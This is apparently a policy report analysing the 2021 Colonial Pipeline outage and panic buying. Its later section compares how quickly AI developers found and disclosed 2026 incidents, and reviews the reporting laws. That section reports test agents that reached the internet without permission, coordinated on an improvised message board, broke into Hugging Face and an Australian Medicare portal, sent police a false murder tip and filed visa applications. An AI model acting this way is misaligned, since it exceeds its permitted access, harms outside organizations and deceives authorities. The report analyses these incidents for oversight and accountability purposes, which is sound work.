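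The number of available trucks and drivers is unknown. Balakrishnan, Colavito and colleagues (2024) make this lack of information one of their main criticisms in *Unified Response to National Transportation Disruptions*, a study of 14 disruptions for MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that advises the government. They suggest that better data on truck and rail capacity might have helped the Energy and Transportation departments ease the shortage sooner.

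Trucks had to replace less than 100 million gallons because Colonial had run well below capacity over the previous year and operated a few smaller lines during the outage. A second pipeline from the Gulf can carry 720,000 barrels a day as far as Washington, according to *Cyberattack halts fuel movement on Colonial petroleum pipeline* (2021) by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency. That pipeline was already in use, but the EIA noted that the Northeast could also import fuel from Europe and Canada. Even so, replacing only a tenth of Colonial's capacity by truck would have taken more than 1,100 loads a day.

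### Fuel already in storage

Stored fuel did much more than the waivers to supply the East Coast during the outage. On May 7 the Lower Atlantic states, from Virginia and West Virginia to Florida, held 24.6 million barrels of gasoline, 7 percent below the five-year average, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Average US retail gasoline price exceeds $3/gal for first time*. That is just over a billion gallons, or about ten days of Colonial's full flow. The comparison is rough because Colonial also carries diesel and jet fuel and serves other regions. Some of the stored gasoline must also stay in tanks and pipes to keep them working.

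Some terminals can be empty even when the regional total looks adequate, and fuel in Florida's ports does not help drivers in the Carolinas. Panic buying also emptied stations faster than trucks could refill them. S&P Global published an estimate that drivers had hoarded about five million barrels of gasoline, twice what Colonial can carry in a day.

East Coast gasoline stocks totaled 64.6 million barrels on April 30, according to EIA figures, and about 60 million by mid-May. They rose by 340,000 barrels in the following week but were still 11.2 percent below the five-year average, the widest gap since January 2013, according to S&P Global. The country had enough gasoline, but much of it was on the Gulf Coast, where stocks at that point were 7.4 percent above their average, even after falling by more than two million barrels once the pipeline was running.

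Colonial's restart brought far more fuel than the ships sailing under waivers. S&P Global (2021) reported that the company had taken an extra two million barrels from refineries to send out when it reopened, which was five times the two ships' combined cargo. Fuel moves through the line at only three to five miles an hour, but the pipe was already full, so deliveries to most markets had begun by May 13. OPIS's *Colonial Pipeline Shutdown Analysis* (2021) reported on May 18 that the flow was back to normal, though terminals and stations still had to catch up.

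Colonial restarted without the computer systems it used for tickets, shippers' orders and inventory, according to Argus. This weakens the theory that damage to business computers kept the line closed, at least as it applies to those three systems.

### Prompt help or mostly a signal

The first reasons to call the waivers a signal are their size and timing. In The Arnold Companies' *Nation Nervously Awaits News On Colonial Pipeline Shutdown*, a fuel distributor told customers there was "no good way to replace 100 million gallons/day of supply" and mocked officials for trying to look helpful. Bloomberg reported the argument that the pipeline would probably be running before any ship using a waiver reached the East Coast, which proved right.

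Homeland Security also chose the narrowest form of Jones Act waiver, covering a single company. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners had predicted that Jones Act waivers could affect markets more than the EPA's waivers but would be harder politically. The main Jones Act lobby did not object to a waiver for one company, according to The Maritime Executive's *Biden Administration Issues Jones Act Waiver for Foreign-Flag Tanker*. A broad waiver would have met more resistance and could have helped only if the outage had lasted for weeks. A later case suggests that a waiver can have more effect when it has more time to work. In May 2026, *EIA Digest*, from the cargo-tracking firm Kpler, attributed unusually low gasoline stocks on the Gulf Coast to a Jones Act waiver and the resulting shipments east.

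The waivers look better when judged by what officials knew at the time. On May 10, the federal *National Critical Functions Assessment* (2021) described the date of full restoration as unknown. Colonial hoped to be running by the end of the week, but a ransomware victim's first estimate is too unreliable to plan a region's fuel supply around. If the outage had lasted three weeks, longer shifts and mixed grades would have mattered a great deal, and the government would have lost time by waiting to see how long it would last.

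The relief was also useful after the restart. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm told the Associated Press that shortages at gas stations peaked on the night of May 13, and trucks had to refill thousands of stations. The EPA's *May 28, 2021, Third Fuel Waiver Concerning Conventional and Reformulated Gasoline* (2021) extended the agency's relief to June 6, and the drivers' exemption lasted until June 18 in ten states. The FMCSA justified its extension by saying that emergency conditions "have not abated", which is hard to reconcile with the fact that the pipeline had been running normally for more than two weeks. Low stocks are a better justification, but the agency may also have found it easier to extend the relief than to end it.

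Balakrishnan and colleagues list the trucking measures among the things that went well and praise federal and state agencies for working together on them, but conclude that industry and government acted independently and that "a cohesive response did not occur". Both can be true, since the agencies coordinated with one another while Colonial handled its own recovery. The study relied on public sources and does not estimate how much extra fuel the trucks carried.

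The Blue Book Project's *Innovative Approaches to Consequence Management*, a white paper that Virginia's emergency management agency published on its website, is more favorable and credits the waivers with increasing the fuel available. Its sources are an Energy Department summary, an EPA announcement and a May 10 news story that predates any EPA waiver, and none of them measured results. It also cites the EIA's May 11 article for a claim that Atlanta set up temporary fuel storage, which the article doesn't mention. The paper is better evidence that Virginia's planners like waivers than that these waivers worked. Its statement that stored fuel, imports and Jones Act ships met the need fits the inventory figures much better than its claim about the waivers does.

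The Department of Energy's summary lists the federal measures but not how much fuel each one moved. Without those figures, the drivers' hours waiver seems the most likely to have helped, because it came three days before the restart and suited the work trucks had to do. The second EPA waiver probably helped some terminals, but it came less than a day before the restart. The Jones Act waivers did not shorten the shortage.

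Other measures were aimed at the pipeline itself. According to White House (2021), pipeline safety regulators promised not to penalize Colonial for using emergency staff who lacked the usual qualifications. The regulators also helped with its manual service between North Carolina and Maryland, which may have delivered more fuel than either ship. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission was ready to make Colonial send fuel first to the areas that needed it most, if a company shipping on the pipeline asked. On May 11, railroad officials were still asking operators whether trains could carry fuel inland from the ports.

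The waivers did not bring in enough fuel before the pipeline restarted to justify putting the Energy Department in charge on that ground alone. But they came from officials who regulate trucks, gasoline and shipping, so the FBI and CISA could keep investigating the attack while those officials dealt with the fuel supply.

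## Public messages and panic buying

Drivers rushed to fill up, draining East Coast gasoline tanks faster than their usual buying would have. The Well News' *How Consumers Created A Pop-Up Gas Crisis* reported more than 12,000 empty stations at the end of the week. Colonial, the White House and several governors tried to calm the public, but mostly didn't say when fuel would reach a particular town.

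### What the company and officials told the public

McGraw Hill's *Gasoline Pipeline Hack Causes Fuel Shortage on East Coast* (2021) quotes an early statement in which Colonial said it had "proactively" taken some systems offline, which had "temporarily halted all pipeline operations". By Sunday, May 9, the company had restarted some smaller lines but given no date for restarting the main ones, according to Reuters (2021). Drivers in some of the states Colonial served were already filling their tanks.

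At midday on May 10, Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall denied that there was a supply shortage. When a reporter then asked for a timeline, she talked about prices and supply without giving a date, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021). She also passed on Colonial's view that the pipeline could return "relatively quickly". The company said the same day that it expected to restore most service by the end of the week. Late that evening, press secretary Jen Psaki said the White House was "monitoring supply shortages in parts of the Southeast", as Lefebvre and Geller (2021) reported for Politico. Both statements about shortages may have been accurate when made, but a driver who heard both had reason to doubt the first.

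Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm gave the fullest account at a White House briefing on May 11. She said Colonial would be ready to decide on a full restart by the close of business the next day, and that deliveries would then take a few days to recover. The places most at risk, she said, were the Carolinas, Tennessee, Georgia and southern Virginia, where the shutdown affected about 70 percent of supplies. She described a "supply crunch" but said there was no gasoline shortage and "no cause for hoarding". She did not say how many days of gasoline those states had in storage. She also warned that the next couple of days would be challenging, which gave drivers there a sensible reason to fill up even if they still had half a tank.

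Governors sent mixed signals. Ron DeSantis of Florida declared a state of emergency on May 11, although most of his state's fuel arrives by ship. A declaration gives a governor useful powers, but drivers also take it as a sign that something is badly wrong. After the pipeline restarted, Roy Cooper of North Carolina said there was fuel in and around the state and that tankers needed several days to deliver it (North Carolina Governor's Office, 2021).

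By then the federal message had changed too. Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg acknowledged at the White House on May 12 that the attack was affecting fuel supply "for some Americans". Colonial began restarting the pipeline that evening and warned that the supply chain would need "several days" to return to normal, according to REVOLT's *Are drivers’ panic buying of gas worsening an ongoing cyber issue?* On May 13 President Biden's message was that there was "an end in sight", according to Rev's *Press Secretary Jen Psaki White House Press Conference Transcript May 13* (2021). On May 14 PBS NewsHour's *White House press secretary Jen Psaki holds briefing* (2021) described Washington's gas stations as nearly empty.

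Under PPD-41, officials generally defer to the victim on public notification, and they did so on May 10. Sherwood-Randall said Colonial was responsible for returning the pipeline to service. Anne Neuberger left it to the company to say whether it had paid a ransom, though Colonial had paid one two days earlier. This deference helps explain why the government announced no restart date of its own. It doesn't explain why officials didn't estimate at either briefing how long regional stocks would last, since the EIA collects stock figures itself. On May 11, Granholm also showed that officials could publish a company's plans once its chief executive had shared them.

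### Stations without fuel

The daily outage figures come from GasBuddy, an app that tracks prices and availability at more than 140,000 stations, according to *Colonial Pipeline cyberattack* by Houston's Eagle. GasBuddy relies heavily on its users' reports. Drivers probably report an empty station on a busy road sooner than one in the countryside, and more people open the app during a crisis, so the figures show the direction of change better than the exact share of empty pumps.

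On May 11, 8.5 percent of North Carolina's stations and 7.7 percent of Virginia's reported running out of gas, according to Fortune (2021). The table also gives figures for early May 12 from CNN's *Gas stations in the southeast run out of gas*, for later that day from The Drive's *65 Percent of All North Carolina Gas Stations Run Dry*, and for May 13 from AP's *Gas crunch continues across much of US after pipeline hack* (2021).

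| Place | 7 a.m., May 12 | Later, May 12 | May 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 24.8% | 65% | Nearly 70% |
| Georgia | 15.4% | – | About half |
| Virginia | 15% | – | More than half |
| South Carolina | 13.4% | – | About half |
| Florida | 4.2% | About 10% | – |
| Tennessee | 2.8% | 16% | – |
| Washington, D.C. | – | About 10% | More than half |

The jump in North Carolina's share of gas stations without fuel, from 25 to 65 percent within a day, looks too large to be entirely real, and GasBuddy may have changed how it counted stations. But Charlotte's share also doubled, from 35 percent on Tuesday night to 71 percent in figures that Bloomberg's *3 out of 4 gas stations are dry* (2021) published on Wednesday. A change in counting could have inflated that rise too, but it probably doesn't explain all of it, given the long lines and the pleas from officials.

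Gas stations recovered slowly. The share of North Carolina stations without fuel peaked above 70 percent and was still 47 percent on May 18, according to ABC11's *Fuel outages at NC gas stations continue to fall* (2021). A day later, trucks in the Lower Atlantic region were loading only 4 percent less gasoline at wholesale terminals than before the outage, according to DTN's *Truckers Shift to Overdrive During Colonial Pipeline Outage* (2021). The terminals had largely recovered by then, and the delay was in delivering fuel to thousands of empty stations.

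### Lost supply and extra demand

The EIA measures demand weekly and nationally, by counting fuel that leaves refineries and terminals, so its figures cannot show a rush on the pumps in one state. GasBuddy estimates daily demand from purchases on its payment card, whose holders may react faster than other drivers. On May 10 its figures showed demand up 32.5 percent from the previous week along the East Coast and 13.1 percent along the Gulf Coast. The Gulf Coast, where most of the refineries are, had plenty of gasoline as a whole, so its increase reflects ordinary growth after the pandemic, nervous drivers, or both. Later in the week, WTOP's *America's gas panic has a long history* (2021) put the increase at more than 40 percent in states from Virginia to Florida.

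A rough calculation separates the two causes. Suppose a state normally sells 100 units of gasoline a day and gets 70 of them through Colonial, in line with Granholm's figure. With the pipeline shut:

- If drivers buy as usual, stocks fall by 100 − 30 = 70 units a day.
- If drivers buy 40 percent more, stocks fall by 140 − 30 = 110 units a day.

Lost supply then accounts for 70 of the 110 units drained, or nearly two-thirds, and extra buying accounts for the other 40. Stocks that would have lasted ten days without the extra buying last a little over six.

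In the first few days, extra buying affected individual stations much more than the pipeline shutdown did. Terminals still had fuel to send, so many stations could get their usual deliveries. But the analyst Tom Kloza said some stations were selling three or four times their normal volume. At that rate, a station with two days' stock could be empty by evening even with the pipeline running.

An earlier Colonial shutdown supports this reading. In September 2016 a leak closed the company's gasoline line for 12 days. Higher Rock Education (2016), a blog by a North Carolina resident, quoted the governor as saying that the state was getting a third of its normal supply, and dated the long lines there to September 18, nine days after the leak. In 2021 hundreds of the state's stations were out of gasoline after four days. Below-average regional stocks in 2021 may explain part of the difference,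 but drivers' behavior probably explains more.

Prices did little to slow the rush. The national average rose from $2.96 to $3.03 a gallon in the week to May 17, according to Haver Analytics' *U.S. Retail Gasoline Price Breaches $3.00 For the First Time Since 2014* (2021), which matches the EIA's weekly survey of filling stations. Gasoline futures, which reflect what traders expect, were only about 1.5 percent above their May 7 level in Argus' *US gasoline, diesel prices respond to Colonial outage*, compared with a 9 percent rise in a week during the 2016 closure (Fortune, 2016). Granholm had promised "no tolerance for price gouging", and many states limit price rises during a declared emergency. Those limits protect poorer drivers from sudden increases, but when prices stay low, fuel goes to the drivers who arrive first.

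### Shortages beyond the pipeline's reach

If losing the pipeline had been the only cause of the shortages, places that barely used it should have had none. Florida is a good test because the pipeline runs north through Alabama and Georgia and does not enter the state, although Reuters listed Florida on May 9 among the states that relied on Colonial for most of their fuel. Bloomberg found that cities south of the panhandle, where most Floridians live, were "looking good" on May 12. In Pensacola, in the panhandle, 73 percent of stations were out of fuel.

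Some shortages elsewhere in northern Florida are hard to blame on the pipeline. In Alachua County, around Gainesville, officials called residents' fears unfounded, but drivers kept hoarding until stations ran short, according to The Alligator, a student newspaper. First Coast News' *Panic buying after Colonial Pipeline hack causes gas shortages* (2021) also blamed panic buying for shortages around Jacksonville. In Mississippi, Agriculture Commissioner Andy Gipson said the pipeline supplied 30 percent of the state's gasoline and that its closure would not affect availability, according to The Natchez Democrat's *People created shortage of gas, not pipeline* (2021), but drivers still rushed to the pumps.

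The outages in Florida and Mississippi point to hoarding, but they affected about 10 percent of stations or fewer, compared with about half or more in North Carolina, Virginia, Georgia and South Carolina. A rush of buyers could empty stations in a place with good supplies, but the widespread shortages came where the rush coincided with the loss of the pipeline. Some of Florida's outages may also have occurred because trucks were carrying its fuel north.

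Kloza counted Alabama among the states most dependent on Colonial, yet fewer than 10 percent of its stations were out of fuel on May 12. The state is close to the Gulf refineries, so trucks could fetch fuel from elsewhere. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Some Regions See Gas Price Surges After a Storm* describes research on Colonial's 2016 outages in which ship, rail and truck links helped explain why prices rose more in some regions than in others. A state's dependence on the pipeline is therefore a poor guide to its risk unless officials also know how quickly it can get fuel some other way.

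### How a run on fuel feeds itself

In a hypothetical town with one gas station, 600 drivers each have a 16-gallon tank and use 2 gallons a day. They normally refill at a quarter tank, so each buys 12 gallons every six days. On an ordinary morning, 100 cars are at each of six levels: 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 gallons. Only the 100 cars with 4 gallons need fuel, so the station sells 1,200 gallons that day.

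Then drivers hear about a shutdown and decide to fill up at three-quarters of a tank, or 12 gallons. Five of the six groups arrive on the same day, and together they want:

100 × (12 + 10 + 8 + 6 + 4) = 4,000 gallons

That is more than three times normal sales, although nobody has driven more than usual. If the station started the day with 3,000 gallons, it runs out after serving about 375 of the 500 drivers, and the 125 it turns away may include people with nearly empty tanks. They drive to the next town and lengthen the line there. People who were content with the 14 gallons in their tanks see the lines and join them.

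Once most tanks are full, the town again buys an average of 1,200 gallons a day. But drivers now stop for 4 gallons every two days, so the station serves 300 cars a day instead of 100. Lines can therefore last for days after total sales return to normal.

A Chattanooga Times Free Press columnist described the same process. When he saw pictures of people filling plastic bags with gasoline, he first thought they were idiots and then thought, "maybe there really is a gas shortage. I better go fill up my car." Two of the pictures on Facebook were from 2019, and one was from Mexico.

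Hofmann and Reinmuth (2025), in *Consumer Welfare and Misallocation in Panic Buying of Gasoline*, used card payments and station waiting times to study a similar run on gasoline in Britain in September 2021. It began when notes from a private government meeting about delivery problems leaked to the press. In the first five days after the leak, up to 40 percent more people refilled than usual, waits reached 30 minutes and prices hardly moved. In the worst-hit areas, people who normally refueled at least every five days became less likely to get fuel, while those who could have waited bought early. The UK had no immediate loss of supply, so the leak is a convincing cause of the rush.

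### What the studies of the Colonial episode can show

The most rigorous study of the Colonial case, an article in *Economics Letters* by Tsvetan Tsvetanov and Srishti Slaria, used daily prices of regular gasoline by city. Their method, difference-in-differences, compared the price change in affected areas with the change elsewhere over the same days, to remove the general rise in prices as the economy reopened (University of Kansas, *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported*, 2021). The shutdown added about 4 cents a gallon on average. It had almost no effect on prices until the end of the six-day shutdown, but the effect lasted afterward.

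If the shutdown also raised prices in the comparison cities, that method would understate its effect. The study measures only what drivers paid, so it gives no evidence about the lines or about drivers who found no fuel.

*Communicating Scarcity* (2025), a Virginia Tech case study, argues that early overbuying, media coverage and viral posts reinforced one another, and that low trust in public institutions and poor official communication made matters worse. This is plausible, and the study rightly treats many buyers as reasonable people responding to what they saw. But it covers one episode and has no comparison group that didn't receive the official messages, so it cannot show whether those messages increased or reduced buying.

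*It's more than just money* (2023) includes the panic buying in a wider map of harms from ransomware. It traces a chain from the closed pipeline to anxious drivers, higher prices and a car that caught fire while carrying four cans of gasoline. This outline of cause and effect is useful, but the study doesn't estimate how much each step contributed.

### Whether a restart date would have calmed drivers

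The consultancy Wood Mackenzie thought officials' pleas against panic buying had clearly had little effect, since stations from Florida to Maryland ran out of fuel. The pleas did not stop the run, but they may have slowed it, or made it worse by drawing attention to it. The outage figures fit either possibility.

Hofmann and Reinmuth's model supports the view that drivers needed a credible date for resupply. A driver who trusts that the station will have fuel tomorrow doesn't need to line up today, whatever others do, whereas a bank depositor has to worry about other people's withdrawals even if the bank is sound. They estimate that British drivers saw only a 45 percent chance of resupply, low enough to make filling up early worthwhile. But the model assumes that this belief is important, and they did not test whether an official promise could change it.

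The American evidence gives less support for announcing a restart date. Colonial gave a target on May 10 and met it, yet outages multiplied over the next two days. Drivers may have doubted the estimate of a company still recovering from an attack. But even the restart, on the evening of May 12, did not stop the share of empty stations in Washington from rising from about 10 percent to more than half by the next day's reports. Some of those stations were probably already running out. In 2016, news outlets had reported by September 17 that Colonial aimed to restart by September 22, but lines still formed at gas stations in North Carolina on September 18. The company reopened the pipeline a day early.

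In both years the announced date was for the pipeline's return to service, but drivers needed to know when their own station would get a delivery, and fuel still had to travel through the pipeline and then by truck. Announcing a date in the first hours, before people saw queues at stations, might have worked better, but on May 8 Colonial did not yet know how badly the attack had damaged its computers and could not honestly have promised one.

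Local information might have done more to reassure drivers. The Blue Book Project reports that several cities used digital billboards and apps to show where fuel was available, but it does not measure the effect. Governors could also have limited early refills. Hofmann and Reinmuth simulated a rule allowing only drivers with less than half a tank to buy fuel. The rule worked well when drivers were too pessimistic about resupply, as they probably were in most of Florida. It was harmful when a long shortage was likely, because it stopped people who depended on their cars from preparing.

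## How long AI developers took to find and report their own incidents

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their AI agents, programs that act on a computer by themselves to complete a task, had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. FireEye and Colonial had to decide whether to report attacks on themselves, but these developers were the source of the intrusions and sometimes knew of one before the victim did.

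For SolarWinds and Colonial, disclosure lag ended when the government learned of the attack. For most of the AI cases, a more useful end point is the day the developer notified the organization affected by its agents, which was often a government body.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, the company said it had detected the intrusion earlier that week and reported it to law enforcement. Detection therefore took two to five days. At the time, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had carried out the attack but not whose model the agent used.

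OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI's staff began investigating after an alert about odd activity in the company's research systems. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. The companies then realized they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

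OpenAI therefore took nine days from the first break-in to connect its agents to Hugging Face, and it did so four days after the victim had gone public. But its staff had seen warnings much earlier, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
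- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On July 5, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of a shared software server. They took it offline and tightened its settings, and the tests resumed on July 7.

On a strict reading, OpenAI's detection lag was close to zero in May, but it took another 55 days to discover that its agents had attacked another company. OpenAI said the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another in early July. The Justice Department may have been in a similar position in 2020, if it did investigate an attack involving Orion seven months before anyone recognized the campaign.

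OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several of them. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the episode, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period began after all three warnings, so the public account of them comes mostly from OpenAI.

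### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 18, or early on June 19 in Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the country's Medicare health insurance. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed old test runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put the total delay at 84 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, but that count uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. With Australian dates for both, the delay was 83 days. OpenAI took at most 54 days to notice the breach and then at least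 29 to tell anyone in Australia.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the government's response from emails and text messages that a minister released on November 23. OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on September 15, told the country's signals intelligence agency that afternoon and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear of the breach until September 19, nine days after the email.

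Services Australia had reason to check first, since the inbox also receives hoaxes and the agency rated the breach as low in impact. But a direct contact there could have saved a day and a half. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that Albanese called the manner of the notification unacceptable.

On September 18, the Australian agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced a framework for reporting misbehavior by its models, with six examples, none of them the Medicare breach. Under the framework, cases affecting an outside organization go on a slower track, with a first notice "as soon as possible". The public learned of the Medicare breach in late September, when Albanese spoke about it in New York.

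OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. He said the company had waited to understand more of the facts, and had learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kevin Mandia of FireEye made much the same argument to senators in 2021. Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

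### Anthropic, Google and an outside laboratory

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organizations during tests, first in April (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The company had begun reviewing its test records in July, so it probably discovered the April intrusion two to four months after it happened.

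Anthropic then widened the search to tests in which it had deliberately given Claude internet access, and published a set of less serious cases on October 9. In one, on July 18, a model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to the police account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28 and told police on October 7. Police called the delay unacceptable. No investigator had seen the tip, because a website filter had marked it as spam.

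Another model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them. The sources disagree on the dates. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, puts them in May and August. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the conservative commentary site PJ Media, cites a State Department official as saying that 19 arrived in August 2025 and one in May 2026. Anthropic found these cases in late September, according to the White House statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. If the State Department official is right, the first 19 went unnoticed for about 13 months.

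Google's case is the least documented. One of its Gemini models broke into outside systems in May, which the company confirmed in September. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, puts the gap at roughly four months. Without knowing when Google found out, nobody can tell how much of that time went to detection and how much to disclosure.

Transluce, an outside laboratory, recorded at least one further case, a crude, failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. OpenAI itself had acknowledged that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

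### The lags side by side

The SolarWinds row counts from the first infected update.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Detection lag | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | A victim, FireEye | 7 to 8 months | 37 days at most |
| Colonial Pipeline | The victim, from the ransom note | At least 8 days | Hours |
| Hugging Face | The victim | 2 to 5 days; OpenAI took 9 | 3 days at most for the victim; same day for OpenAI |
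| Medicare portal | The developer | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Anthropic's April intrusion | Probably the developer | 2 to 4 months | Under a month, to the public |
| Philadelphia police tip | The developer | 72 days | 9 days |
| Visa applications | The developer | About 13 months for the first, if they date from 2025 | Under 3 weeks |
| Gemini intrusions | Unclear | Unknown | About 4 months, including detection |

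The developers mostly found their incidents sooner than anyone found the SolarWinds intrusion, but they had an advantage over FireEye because the agents ran on the developers' own computers, which recorded the agents' actions. OpenAI's agents were also not trying to stay hidden for months, as the Russian service was. Even 54 days is slow for a company with such records.

Hugging Face noticed its intruders quickly partly because the agents took thousands of separate actions in its systems over a weekend. By contrast, the Medicare agent created one small test file and read some others, and an unfinished visa form looks like any other abandoned form. Organizations may therefore have little chance of noticing the smaller incidents, and will depend on the developer to tell them.

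Even Hugging Face had to rely on the developer to find out whose agents had attacked it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. A marker identifying the developer could have spared Hugging Face several days of uncertainty, provided the agents could not remove it.

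Colonial had good reason to call the FBI on the first morning because its pipeline had stopped and it needed help. OpenAI had no comparable emergency in August. The Medicare agent had finished its work two months earlier, and reporting the breach would bring the company only embarrassment and legal trouble. These incentives explain why Colonial took hours and OpenAI took 29 days better than any uncertainty about the facts does.

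### How much so few cases can show

Most of the long detection lags reflect when the companies started looking. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their old records in July and August, after Hugging Face's disclosure suggested there might be incidents to find. A search that begins in July can only find an April incident at least two months after it happened. If the companies now check every test as it runs, they could find future incidents much sooner than the 2026 figures suggest.

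The record also omits incidents that nobody has noticed, which would have the longest lags. OpenAI was reviewing its tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Earlier incidents may stay hidden unless a victim finds them.

Nobody can yet work out how common these incidents are. Parnes counted about 30 cases that four developers had disclosed by early December, about half of which had reached outsiders. He co-founded a company that sells security services, so he has an interest in the problem looking serious, but his count may well be too low. Two months earlier, Kwon had told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organizations. One incident can affect many organizations, so the two figures may be compatible, but many affected organizations have probably not been named publicly. Calculating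 a rate would also require the total number of runs. OpenAI's review covered billions of test and training runs, but nobody has published a comparable figure for the rest of the industry.

Comparing the companies is even riskier, because a developer that searches hard will report more incidents than one that barely looks. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites, which is reassuring only to the extent that its search was thorough.

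The end dates in the table are more reliable than the discovery dates. Australian emails confirm when OpenAI's warning arrived, and Philadelphia police confirm when Anthropic told them. But only OpenAI can say when its staff first understood the Medicare breach, and only Anthropic knows what happened inside the company on September 28. A company has some reason to give a later discovery date when a legal deadline is counted from that date.

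### Who must report, to whom and how fast

No federal statute requires AI developers in general to report when their own systems misbehave, though state law, European law and a White House demand cover parts of the problem.

| Rule | In effect | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" for serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
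| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days for critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours for critical safety incidents; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's new AI office, DIGIT; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| Super Intelligence Force demand | October 9, 2026 | "Immediately" | The government and affected parties |

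The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories promise a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Illinois's law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois duties as similar to California's, with independent audits added.

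New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that give it reasonable grounds to believe one has, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The reporting duty covers anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish safety plans. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

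State reporting deadlines apply only to incidents that the law covers, and most of the 2026 cases would not qualify. GovAI reports that California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below their threshold. New York's definition looks similarly narrow. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the law covers loss of control over a model, or theft of its underlying files, if someone dies or is injured as a result. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face or Services Australia incidents. The law also defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

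The EU's rule is broader. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, which Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers reportable under the act. He warns that future incidents may not be.

If New York's rule had been in force and had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 15, three days after the latest date it could have learned of the breach and 26 days before it emailed Services Australia. The deadline would not have shortened the preceding 54 days, and the report would have gone to a regulator in New York, so Australia would still have been waiting for someone to pass it on. A rule written to protect victims would need to name them as recipients, with a contact that someone reads.

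The public would learn little from New York's reports, because the law exempts them from public-records requests. Secrecy may make companies more candid. Hoefer points out that an honest account of what failed, and when engineers knew, is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. GovAI suggests testing legal protection for early reports, similar to the protection Brad Smith and Senator Cornyn suggested for cyberattack reports in 2021. GovAI also suggests extending reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, where the 2026 cases arose.

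Even once its rule takes effect, the 2022 reporting law for critical infrastructure would not require AI developers to report intrusions their agents made into other organizations' systems. The law puts the duty to report on the operator that suffers an attack, so developers would have to report only intrusions into their own systems, and only if the rule covered them.

### The federal response

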